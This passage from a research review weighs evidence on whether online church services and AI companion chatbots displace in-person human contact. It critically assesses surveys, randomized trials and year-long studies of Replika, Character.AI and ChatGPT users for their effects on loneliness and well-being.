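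Martyr's respondents were hardly typical, though. They were volunteers, and 71% had been going to Mass on weekdays as well as Sundays. They were also Catholics, who should be the group least likely to replace church with a stream. And they answered within months of the reopening, when many were probably still glad to be back. A similar study of Baptists who used to go twice a month would be a harder test, especially if it were done two years after reopening.

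### What comes through the screen

Pew asked people who attend services in person and people who watch them about their experience. The table gives the share who were very or extremely satisfied with the sermon and the music, and the share who felt a strong connection with the people in the room.

| | Attend in person | Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the sermon | 74% | 68% |
| Satisfied with the music | 69% | 54% |
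| Strongly connected to people in the room | 65% | 28% |

Sermons lose very little when streamed, but music loses more, perhaps because singing along at home is not much like singing in a crowd. Connection with other people fell by more than half. Viewers felt even less connected to one another, and only 22% reported a strong bond.

Some of the gap in connection comes from who the viewers are. Many were watching a church they had never visited, so we wouldn't expect them to feel close to its members. A fairer comparison would ask people who both attend and watch the same congregation how connected they feel when doing each. Pew asked people who both attend and watch services which they prefer, and 76% chose going in person while 11% chose watching.

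The gap also varies between traditions. Among viewers who belong to historically Black Protestant churches, 42% felt strongly connected to the people attending in person, not far below the 50% of Catholics who felt strongly connected when attending in person themselves. Black Protestants also watch the most: 54% watch at least monthly, and 20% watch monthly without attending in person that often. Something about these churches or their members seems to help viewers feel more connected, though Pew's figures do not show what.

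### Health and loneliness

For decades researchers have found that people who attend services regularly are healthier than people who don't. *"Electronic Church" 2.0* (Upenieks, Hill and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this also holds for online worship, using a national sample of 1,717 Americans during the pandemic. In-person attendance was associated with better mental and physical health, but virtual attendance was not associated with either once the researchers adjusted for other differences between people.

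They suggest that the benefit may depend on being physically close to other worshippers. But poor health also keeps people at home. A man with heart failure may watch the stream because he can't manage the church steps, and counting people like him would make virtual attendance look less healthy even if it did them good.

The strict lockdown in the United Kingdom in spring 2020 removed part of this difficulty. Nobody could attend in person, so healthier worshippers could not choose in-person services over online ones. In *Associations of online religious participation during COVID-19 lockdown with subsequent health*, Shiba, Cowden and colleagues (2023) followed 8,951 adults and compared those who had taken part in religious activities online during the lockdown with those who had not. They adjusted for earlier churchgoing and, where they could, for how participants were doing at the start.

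Online religion was clearly associated with three of 21 outcomes. People who took part at least weekly were less likely to think about harming themselves than people who did not take part. Those who took part less often were happier and more satisfied with life, by about 0.25 standard deviations. These gains may be partly chance, because weekly participants showed no similar gain in happiness and the link with life satisfaction was absent in answers from a month earlier. There was no clear effect on social support. Weekly participants were slightly lonelier afterwards than people who did not take part, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

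*Pre- and Post-Pandemic Religiosity and Mental Health Outcomes* found more benefit. Online attendance during the pandemic predicted lower depression and anxiety, while in-person attendance was only marginally associated with lower depression. The evidence on mental health is therefore mixed. Loneliness is closer to the question of displacement, and the British study gives no sign that watching services or joining online prayer made up for the missing congregation.

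At least one randomised experiment has compared in-person and online services. Van Cappellen, Nelson and McClear (2025) had 43 Christians attend both, in random order, wearing Fitbits. Because each person did both, differences between people who prefer one or the other could not affect the comparison. *Online religious services may be less effective than in person*, an article from Duke's Social Science Research Institute, reports that people's hearts beat faster in church and that they felt more transcendence, a sense of something beyond themselves.

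The heart rates may reflect standing up to sing and walking in from the car park. Patty Van Cappellen herself warned against reading too much into the results, telling the Templeton World Charity Foundation in *What Happens When Worship Goes Virtual*, "We're not suggesting that virtual worship is bad". The experiment compared single services, but most of what a congregation does for its members, such as noticing when they are missing, takes months or years to show.

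### Chat, groups and switching the stream off

A plain livestream is one-to-many, like the bishop's television talk in 1950s New Haven. The pandemic mainly spread what Helland calls "religion online." The email groups that Campbell studied had offered more human contact twenty years earlier, with far simpler technology. Churches can restore some of that contact by opening a chat window beside the video, holding the service as a video call, or running small groups online during the week.

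In the Hartford survey, 51% of online worshippers said they commented or engaged with other people during the service, and 31% helped to run it in some way. Both were more common in small churches, some of which hold services as video calls where everyone can see each other. Yet viewers of the largest churches were more satisfied, perhaps because large churches can afford better cameras and musicians, and people may prefer a polished broadcast to a video call. A church that designed its stream to score well on satisfaction might therefore end up with less contact between its members.

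Pew found that people who prayed aloud, sang or knelt while watching services at home felt more connected to other worshippers than people who just watched, and so did those who watched with someone else. These differences may reflect existing ties to the congregation, since people who already feel close to it are more likely to sing along, and couples who watch together may have attended in person for decades. The findings therefore don't show that churches could make viewers feel more connected by getting them to join in.

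Campbell and Osteen's *Research Summaries and Lessons on Doing Religion and Church Online* describes a study of churches with several sites linked by video. Online services and groups helped members to "consolidate and affirm their feelings of belonging". These people already belonged, and a stronger feeling of belonging might lead them to go to church more often or to feel less guilty about staying away.

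Ending a church's stream would be the simplest way to find out how many people it keeps at home, but researchers do not seem to have followed churches that did this. Attendance figures alone could mislead them. Suppose a church has 100 people in the room and 30 watching online, of whom 12 are housebound and 18 find it convenient. If the church ends the stream and eight of the 18 come back, attendance rises to 108, but the other 22 lose their weekly link with the congregation, including all 12 who are housebound.

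If a church ends its stream, its members can still watch services, because thousands of other churches offer streams. Someone who watches for convenience may switch to a better-produced stream from a church in another state, where nobody knows her. A church that ends its stream therefore learns how its own members respond to losing it, but not what would happen if no church offered one.

A denomination could get a better answer by asking willing churches to end their streams on different, randomly chosen dates, and by surveying viewers as well as counting in-person attendance. Half the churches could keep a private link for housebound members and have someone from the congregation phone them after the service. This would show whether a church can bring back people who stay home for convenience without cutting off those who depend on the stream.

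## Trials that gave people a chatbot to talk to

Researchers can give a chatbot to some volunteers and withhold it from others, whereas they could not choose which churches went online in 2020. Several teams ran such trials between 2023 and 2026, lasting from 15 minutes to six weeks. Nearly all measured loneliness, but few measured how much time the volunteers spent with other people, so the results are better evidence of how people feel after a chat than of displacement.

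### Relief after a quarter of an hour

The best evidence that chatbots help lonely people is a series of experiments described in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the idea for them came from a business-school case study of Replika, whose investors told Julian De Freitas that the app made its users less lonely.

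In April 2023 the team randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some talked to a chatbot called Jessie, and some talked to the same chatbot but believed it was a person. Others talked to another participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone without a device. Everyone answered three questions about loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
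|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot presented as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who talked to the chatbot and by 7.1 among those who talked to another person. De Freitas and his co-authors conclude that the chatbot was "on par only with" human conversation. But the groups were small, and the published averages and test results suggest the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 points in favour of the human partner to about 6 points in favour of the chatbot. Chance could also explain the chatbot's 3.7-point lead over YouTube.

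The human partner was a stranger doing the same paid task, so even strong evidence that the two had equal effects would not show that a chatbot matches a friend. The researchers had also asked everyone to avoid other social activity during the 15 minutes. This made the comparison cleaner, but it meant the experiment could not show whether using a chatbot keeps people from spending time with others.

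In a larger experiment to explore why the chats helped, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same OpenAI model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who talked to a caring chatbot called Jessie and by 2.1 among those who talked to an assistant instructed to stay formal and unemotional. It did not fall among those given a third chatbot, which would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Participants' ratings of how heard they felt were 71 out of 100 for Jessie, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the third chatbot.

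In the team's statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for more of the reduction in loneliness than the chatbot's competence did. But participants rated both at the end of the same chat, so people who came away in a better mood may have rated Jessie more kindly. The comparison between the three chatbots is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. In another experiment, they asked about loneliness only after the chat, in case asking beforehand had influenced people's answers. Jessie's users still reported less loneliness than users of the restricted chatbot.

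### Whether the relief lasts

In April 2024 the same team had people talk for 15 minutes a day over a week to an improved Jessie, which could remember earlier conversations. A control group only answered the loneliness questions each day. All seven days were completed by 314 chatbot users and 362 controls. The users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before the daily chat and 30.7 after it.

The researchers found that chatbot users were less lonely than the control group, but this comparison used the users' scores from just after each chat. The results imply that the control group averaged roughly 36, so users seem to have started each day's chat about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster among the users. The researchers suggest that daily questions about loneliness may have felt like someone checking in.

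The chats relieved loneliness, but most of the relief had worn off by the next day. The version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), refers to "momentary reductions" in loneliness. De Freitas's review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief".

Feeling less lonely is also different from spending more time with people. Loneliness pushes people to seek each other out, as De Freitas and his co-authors point out. Someone who gets relief from a chatbot every night may put off ringing a friend, or their better mood may make the call easier. None of these experiments tracked the rest of people's day to see which happened.

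The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a longer trial at the university, in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

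Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam's users ended up about as lonely as the journal writers, although they reported less negative mood after chatting. This fits the one-week study quite well, because De Freitas's team found the benefit straight after each chat, while Li's team looked for it at the end of two weeks.

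Sam's messages contained more empathy than the students'. But the students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they get to look after someone. Another possible reason is that a fellow student can become a friend or pass on an invitation to a party. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end.

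The human partners had one advantage, since they had met briefly in the laboratory before texting. De Freitas notes this in his review and adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The students were also not very lonely at the start and were surrounded by potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks a chatbot could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults. Li (2025), in the thesis *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, says only that texting a peer "may be more effective".

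Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no lasting improvement or decline in loneliness or "social health". They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants completed a 20-item loneliness scale and an 18-item social health scale, which includes satisfaction with friendships and whether family or friends would help in a crisis. The two groups did not differ significantly on either scale.

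Of the 155 people who finished, 78 had Replika and 77 had the games. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations, so the trial would probably have detected a moderate harm or benefit but not a small one.

Four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 among the word-game players. This offers some reassurance that people don't get hooked on a companion chatbot just by trying it, though any effect on people who choose to use Replika could be much larger.

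### Contact with other people

In the largest of the trials, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did ask participants about their contact with other people (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The 981 adults in the trial used ChatGPT for 28 days and were told to talk to it for at least five minutes a day.

The team randomly assigned each person to one of three modes: text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. They crossed these with three types of conversation, making nine groups. Some people could talk about anything, some got a daily personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, and others got a daily non-personal topic, such as how historical events shaped technology.

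The four outcomes were loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. Emotional dependence meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use that harmed other parts of life.

In the current version of the paper, neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The first version, from March 2025, found that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but that these advantages disappeared with heavy use. It also found that, among heavy users, those with the neutral voice socialised less than those who typed, and that personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier but less dependent.

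The first analysis compared the groups while holding daily use constant, which makes such differences unreliable because the mode itself changed how much people used ChatGPT. Those with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and those who typed averaged 4.4. If longer use is bad for people, holding it constant hides part of the harm an engaging voice does. People who typed for six minutes a day were also probably unusual among text users, so comparing them with voice users loses the balance that randomisation created.

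ChatGPT could have affected all nine groups even though they did not differ, because everyone in the trial used it. If five minutes a day reduced each person's time with other people by half an hour a week, the groups would still look the same. Across the whole sample, both loneliness and socialising fell slightly over the four weeks. Without a group that had no chatbot, the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT was the cause, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the changing season as other possible causes.

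Even with such a group, the trial would have tested a small addition to existing habits, because about half of the participants already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week.

The result that remains in the current version is that people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse on all four outcomes in every condition. The table gives the first version's figures, which adjust for each person's starting level.

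| Outcome | Scale | Average near the start | Coefficient for longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0–5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | 1.20 | +0.04 |

This result is consistent with displacement but does not establish it, because the trial did not randomise how long people used the chatbot. The researchers set a minimum, and participants decided how far to exceed it. Someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may both see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT for longer, and adjusting for her answers on the first day does not account for that change. To find out whether the extra minutes did any harm, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some people to five minutes a day and others to, say, forty.

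The associations were also small, as Guingrich and Graziano stress. "Heavier use" was not very heavy in this trial. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28.

Four weeks is also too short for much displacement to show. A person who stops inviting a friend to coffee may keep getting invitations for months before the friend gives up.

### Whom people would rather confide in

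Chatbots might change whom people prefer to talk to before they change how much time people spend with others. At the start and end of the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports how their answers changed.

| Assigned conversations | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
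|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

The missing control group matters less here because the people who discussed non-personal topics used the same chatbot in the same month. A holiday or a news story about AI should have affected them too, but their preferences hardly changed, so the personal conversations probably caused the change in the other participants. Of all these trials, this result is the clearest sign of how substitution might begin.

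Shi and colleagues call the process "path dependence". For example, someone asks ChatGPT for help with a tense email to a colleague, ends up complaining about the colleague, and gets a warmer reply than expected. The next time something goes wrong, they think of the chatbot sooner. Because this can happen with any assistant, the researchers want laws such as California's 2025 act on companion chatbots to clearly cover general-purpose assistants. They also propose that chatbots tell users when a practical conversation has turned into emotional support and encourage them to raise the same worry with a friend.

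The trial supports only part of this account. The people whose preferences changed most were assigned a personal topic every day for four weeks, so they did not start these conversations by accident. The open-ended group was closer to ordinary use, and its preference for humans fell about half as much. The researchers also measured preference only twice. To show path dependence, they would need to track people's actual choices over time and see whether confiding in an AI once made them more likely to do it again.

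A preference stated in a survey may also not affect what anyone does, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. In the trial, the type of conversation changed people's preferences but had no significant effect on how much they socialised. Perhaps the question was too hypothetical to mean much. Few people have a serious problem to confide in any given month, and those who do may ring the same friend as always.

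The measure of socialising may instead have missed the loss. A woman who has lunch with her sister every Sunday, but now discusses her marriage only with ChatGPT, would report the same amount of contact as before. But her sister would know less about her life, and might be less ready to help if the marriage ended.

A smaller trial had more encouraging results, though they were also self-reported. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study in which Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and increasingly reported that they liked spending time with other people. This is consistent with the result on confiding, because someone could enjoy an evening with friends more after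 already talking through their worries with a chatbot.

### Seeing the chatbot as humanlike

Guingrich and Graziano expected the effects of Replika to depend on how humanlike people thought it was. They asked participants whether it could feel things like pain and love, whether it was conscious, whether it could plan and act morally, and how natural or lifelike it seemed. People who had wanted company more on the first day later rated Replika as more humanlike (correlation 0.40). Those who rated it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends (correlation 0.52). They mostly thought this effect was good.

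The researchers conclude that wanting company leads people to see a chatbot as humanlike, and that seeing it this way makes it affect their human relationships more. But they assigned people to use Replika and did not control how humanlike people found it, so the evidence for both steps is correlational. People who saw Replika as more humanlike believed it had helped their relationships, but they did not score any differently on the social health scale, a detailed questionnaire about those relationships.

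Some of the link may come from survey habits, since people who give high ratings on one odd question may do the same on the next. Participants who attributed more of a mind to the word games also said the games had affected their relationships more, with a correlation of 0.33. The pattern was stronger for Replika, so survey habits are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The two groups did differ on one measure, the desire for social connection. After one and two weeks, Replika users averaged about 1.9 on a five-point scale, against 1.5 for the word-game players, but by the third week the difference was no longer significant. The researchers take this as a wish to connect with other people, which would be good news because someone who wants company may go and find it. However, the researchers only asked whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". Users could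 have had Replika in mind, or the chatbot could have made them more aware of a lack of connection.

### An app that sends its users to other people

Jessie, Sam and Replika were all presented as companions. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose AI coach, Sunnie, has a different purpose. Sunnie talks with users about how they feel and then suggests something to do, such as a breathing exercise, paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. The last two suggestions in effect direct users towards other people, which CBN's telephone counsellors seldom did.

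In the autumn of 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to get the app or join a waiting list. They asked those with the app to use it at least twice a week for six weeks. These students came to feel more that they belonged on campus, while those on the waiting list stayed about the same. Loneliness fell in both groups during the term, but faster among those with the app. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

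De Freitas's review cites the trial as evidence that the app made students feel more connected to their university. The result for belonging supports this, but the result for closeness to the university, the direct measure, was weaker. Its p-value was 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, and researchers conventionally require less than 5%. The differences in belonging and loneliness were only narrowly significant, and all three differences were very small. The team tested many outcomes, and none of the social results would remain significant after a strict correction for this.

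The waiting list is also a weak comparison. Students who know they have received a new well-being app may expect to feel better and so report that they do. In the UBC trial, where the comparison group kept a journal, the chatbot showed no effect on loneliness. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge the problem with using a waiting list. Two of them work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares.

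The researchers suspect that the social benefits came more from the activities than from the chats. This is plausible and would explain why Flourish did better than Sam, but the trial could not separate the effects of the activities from those of the chats. The researchers also did not count how often the students met other people.

A second trial, Flourish Science's *Study of Student Flourishing*, began in September 2025 and aims to enrol 2,500 students. One group uses the app together with a human "buddy". If those students do much better than students who have only the app, that would suggest that Sunnie's advice to talk to someone works best when students already have someone to talk to.

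## Studies that followed companion users for a year

The trials lasted six weeks at most, and the researchers decided which chatbot people used and often what they talked about. Three teams have studied ordinary use over longer periods. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four countries four times over twelve months. Researchers at Stanford University questioned users of Character.AI, then questioned some of them again about a year later. A team led from Aalto University in Finland compared what Replika users wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum.

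### Which changes first

Folk and Dunn's study had 2,149 participants, half in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). All four surveys were completed by 979 people. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, which included regular conversation and companionship as well as asking for advice on a life decision.

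Folk and Dunn asked whether loneliness leads people to chatbots, chatbots make people lonelier, or both. They surveyed people four times, so they could look at which change came first. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot much more in May than he did in January. If chatbot use increases loneliness, he should be lonelier in September than we would expect from his earlier answers. If loneliness increases chatbot use, someone who feels more isolated in May should use a chatbot more in September than we would expect from her earlier use.

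Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with one question about how emotionally isolated people had felt. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but heavier use did not predict a significant fall in connection.

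Elizabeth Dunn thinks the results on the two measures differ because social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she said she would not expect a chatbot to reshape someone's whole self-image. Her explanation is reasonable, but the result on the single question could also be partly due to chance, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is firmer because it held on both measures.

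Dunigan Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and about the same size in both directions. He warned against calling them a "spiral", because something else in people's lives could be driving both the chatbot use and the feeling of isolation. For example, a woman whose marriage is failing might ask ChatGPT in the spring whether to leave, which counts as social use, and feel cut off in the summer after moving out. The failing marriage would explain both, even though the chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn tried to allow for this by asking about breakups, relocations and other major events. A breakup tended to come before a fall in social connection, but not before a rise in chatbot use. Their list would still miss a long quarrel with a friend, or a marriage that was failing but had not ended.

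Folk suspects that people talk to AI instead of a person who "would have been a lot more rewarding". That would be displacement, but the surveys measured how isolated or connected people felt, not how much time they spent with others.

### Character.AI users at a single moment

The first Stanford study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), is a one-time survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in 2026.

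The share of these people who used the app for companionship depends on how it is measured. When asked their main reason for using the app, 11.8% chose companionship. But 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot, and 92.9% of those who donated chats had at least one conversation that the researchers' AI classifier labeled as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, and someone who writes a love scene with a fictional character may not think of that character as company.

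On all three measures, people who used the chatbots for companionship had lower well-being than equally intensive users who did not. For those who named companionship as their main reason, the gap was 0.48, apparently in points on a seven-point scale. Intensive use itself was associated with higher well-being in the survey answers, but not in the donated chats. The intensity scale may explain some of this, because it includes not only hours of use but also whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots, and people who are proud of their hobbies may be happier anyway.

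Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap was wider among heavier users and among people who confided more. It widened with heavier use because well-being rose by 0.30 for each step up in intensity among people with other motives, but stayed roughly flat (0.30 − 0.31) among people who came for companionship. Heavy companionship users were therefore no worse off than light ones. Confiding looks worse, because well-being among companionship users fell by about 0.30 for each step up in self-disclosure.

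But people in distress have more to confide. In the donated chats, 18.0% of the conversations with high self-disclosure involved suicidal thoughts, which much more plausibly led to the conversations than resulted from them. Neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots instead of their stated main reason for using them.

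### People with few friends

The claim that companion chatbots do the most harm to people with few friends is widely repeated. An early abstract by Zhang, Zhao and Hancock listed a lack of strong human support among the conditions that strengthened the link between companion chatbot use and low well-being. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that intensive use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks.

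The revised paper does not support this. People with smaller networks were somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main reason, by about three percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in network size, and they confided more. They also had clearly lower well-being, as people with few friends usually do. But the gap in well-being between companionship users and others was about the same whether people had many friends or few.

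More intensive use went with higher well-being, especially among people with few friends. Each step up in intensity went with a rise in well-being of about 0.36 for someone whose network was one standard deviation below average, and 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above. The researchers also found that having many friends made less difference to well-being among heavy users, and they suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefit of friendship. These figures don't show what caused what, but it is hard to conclude from them that heavy use hurts isolated people most.

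A larger study might still find some concentration of harm. Only about 130 people had named companionship as their main reason for use, so the estimate is imprecise. At one end of the margin of error, the gap in well-being would be about 0.5 for people with small networks and zero for people with large ones. At the other end, the gap would be bigger for people with large networks. Other evidence is no clearer. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people.

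The Stanford survey shows that people with few friends tended to turn to chatbots for company, and that those who did were no closer in well-being to people with many friends.

### The same platform a year later

The follow-up survey, by Zhang and colleagues, comes closest of these studies to testing displacement. Robert Kraut, whose team studied the Pittsburgh families' first years online, is a co-author. The researchers recruited both Stanford samples through the survey site Prolific and asked many of the same questions, so the samples may well overlap. If they do, the follow-up is not fully independent support for the survey.

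The researchers proposed that people who are closely engaged with chatbots stay engaged and then spend less time with other people in person, which lowers their well-being. They tested each link for three kinds of engagement. The table gives standardised effects.

| Kind of engagement | Link with the same engagement a year earlier | Link with time in person | Link with well-being through time in person | Remaining link with well-being |
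|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | 0.42 | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship, from users' descriptions | 0.28 | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.29 | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The first link is well supported. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, although 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots. On the second link, people who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with others. A person one standard deviation above average in intensity spent about a sixth of a standard deviation less time with people than average. On the third, people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14 to 0.15), even compared with people whose well-being had been the same a year before.

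Multiplying the coefficients for each link gives the size of the whole chain. For intensity, it is 0.42 × −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.01. By this route, someone who used Character.AI much more than average at the start would be about a hundredth of a standard deviation worse off a year later, a difference too small to notice.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that less time with people in person "mainly explained" the link between engagement and well-being. Judging from their figures, it explained roughly a quarter to a third of the link. The remainder was not statistically significant, but at −0.05 or −0.06 it was more than twice as large as the part explained by time in person.

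### Why this falls short of displacement

The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't show whether chatbot use came before a drop in that time. This is the middle link, and it matters most for displacement. An isolated year could explain both. Someone who starts working from home in the spring, for example, may see far fewer people by the autumn and spend lunch breaks on Character.AI. The model adjusts for how well that person was doing at the first survey, but not for what happened afterwards. The wording of the question makes such an alternative explanation more likely, because it counted time with co-workers and classmates as well as friends and family. Losing a job could lower someone's score even if they saw their friends as often as before.

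The researchers tried to check whether the timing of their surveys mattered. They simulated chatbot use between the two surveys by combining the answers from both in different proportions. The link between use and well-being stayed negative in every mixture, which they found reassuring, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. We would expect this if unhappiness and chatbot use simply tend to occur at the same time. Use at the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later.

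Of the original sample, 743 people (63%) never answered the second survey. Most had left Prolific, so few can have dropped out because of anything in the study. But the people who returned had been less happy at the start, had used chatbots less intensively and were more often single than those who didn't. The average score for belonging to a community was 4.50 in the first survey and 3.82 in the second, but the second average leaves out many of the happier people, so the gap doesn't by itself show a steep decline among chatbot users. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences between the two groups as well as they could.

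*Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* tests a similar chain by asking users whether companion AI had replaced some of their offline contact. Loneliness seemed more closely linked to believing this than to using the AI. But this study also surveyed people only once, and lonely people may be more likely to blame the app for lost contact.

### Replika users on Reddit

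The Aalto study, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, presented at the CHI conference in 2026), bases its main result on what people wrote on Reddit rather than on questionnaires. The researchers identified Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and took the date of each person's first post in a Replika forum. They then collected what that person had written anywhere on Reddit in the year before and the year after that date.

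The researchers compared 1,984 Replika users with three other groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals but not AI. They matched the groups on how often people posted, the words they used and how much distress their earlier posts showed. Software trained on forums such as r/lonely and r/depression then estimated what share of each person's posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The table shows how much more that share rose among Replika users than in each comparison group, in percentage points.

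| Posts expressing | Compared with users of ChatGPT and similar | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with other Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

The rises are small in absolute terms, at most two posts in a hundred, but they appear against every comparison group. The comparison with ChatGPT users is the most useful because it makes it less likely that a general interest in chatbots explains the change.

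The dividing date causes a problem, though, because a person's posts in Replika forums all come after it by definition. If the researchers included those posts, the share of lonely-sounding posts could rise just because people had found a place to talk about loneliness. A ChatGPT forum, where people mostly trade tips, would not have that effect. The date also marks when people began posting about Replika, which may have been long after they began using it.

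Matching also can't rule out a bereavement or other change in people's lives around that time. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes the work as one of the first causal, long-term studies of its kind, but the causal interpretation holds only if no such event made the groups differ.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of Replika, Character.AI or similar apps, who often described turning to a chatbot at such times. One man who had lost his partner set up a celebrity character as his girlfriend because she was positive, as his partner had been. Others had started out of curiosity or because their friends used the apps. The interviewees tended to grow closer to the chatbot in stages, from trying it out to confiding in it, and some came to dread losing it.

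Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told the university that an AI companion's constant support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships" and that "over time, people stop reaching out". This is a plausible explanation of how AI companions could replace human contact, but the Reddit data don't record whom people saw or phoned.

Some interviewees had used a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation, such as one with a supervisor. The Association for Psychological Science describes a trial from Dunn's laboratory that supports this use. Participants thought of a hard conversation they needed to have, then half prepared for it with an AI while the others talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, so the chatbot encouraged contact with another person.

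### Where the answer depends on the measure

All four studies link using a chatbot for company to loneliness or low well-being, and none found that people who did so were less lonely a year later. To the extent they could test it, the studies also found that lonely people are more likely to seek a chatbot's company, so selection is a serious rival explanation for every harm they report.

The results on harm are less consistent. In the Stanford follow-up, sustained companionship use was significantly linked to lower well-being when an AI model identified that use from people's descriptions, but not when people rated it themselves. On Reddit, Replika users' writing about grief changed tone compared with both groups of AI users, but not compared with people who did not post about AI. Their posting frequency fell relative to two of these groups and rose relative to the third, so whether they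 appear to have withdrawn from Reddit depends on the comparison group.

Even the association between heavy use and well-being differs between the two Stanford papers. It was positive in the original survey but slightly negative in the follow-up, partly because the follow-up compared people who had started with the same level of well-being. Contented heavy users were also among the least likely to return for the second survey, and the researchers' correction may not have fully accounted for this.

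If Folk and Dunn had asked in all four surveys how much time participants spent with other people, they could have seen whether that time fell before or after participants' chatbot use rose.

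## The trial that took AI assistants away

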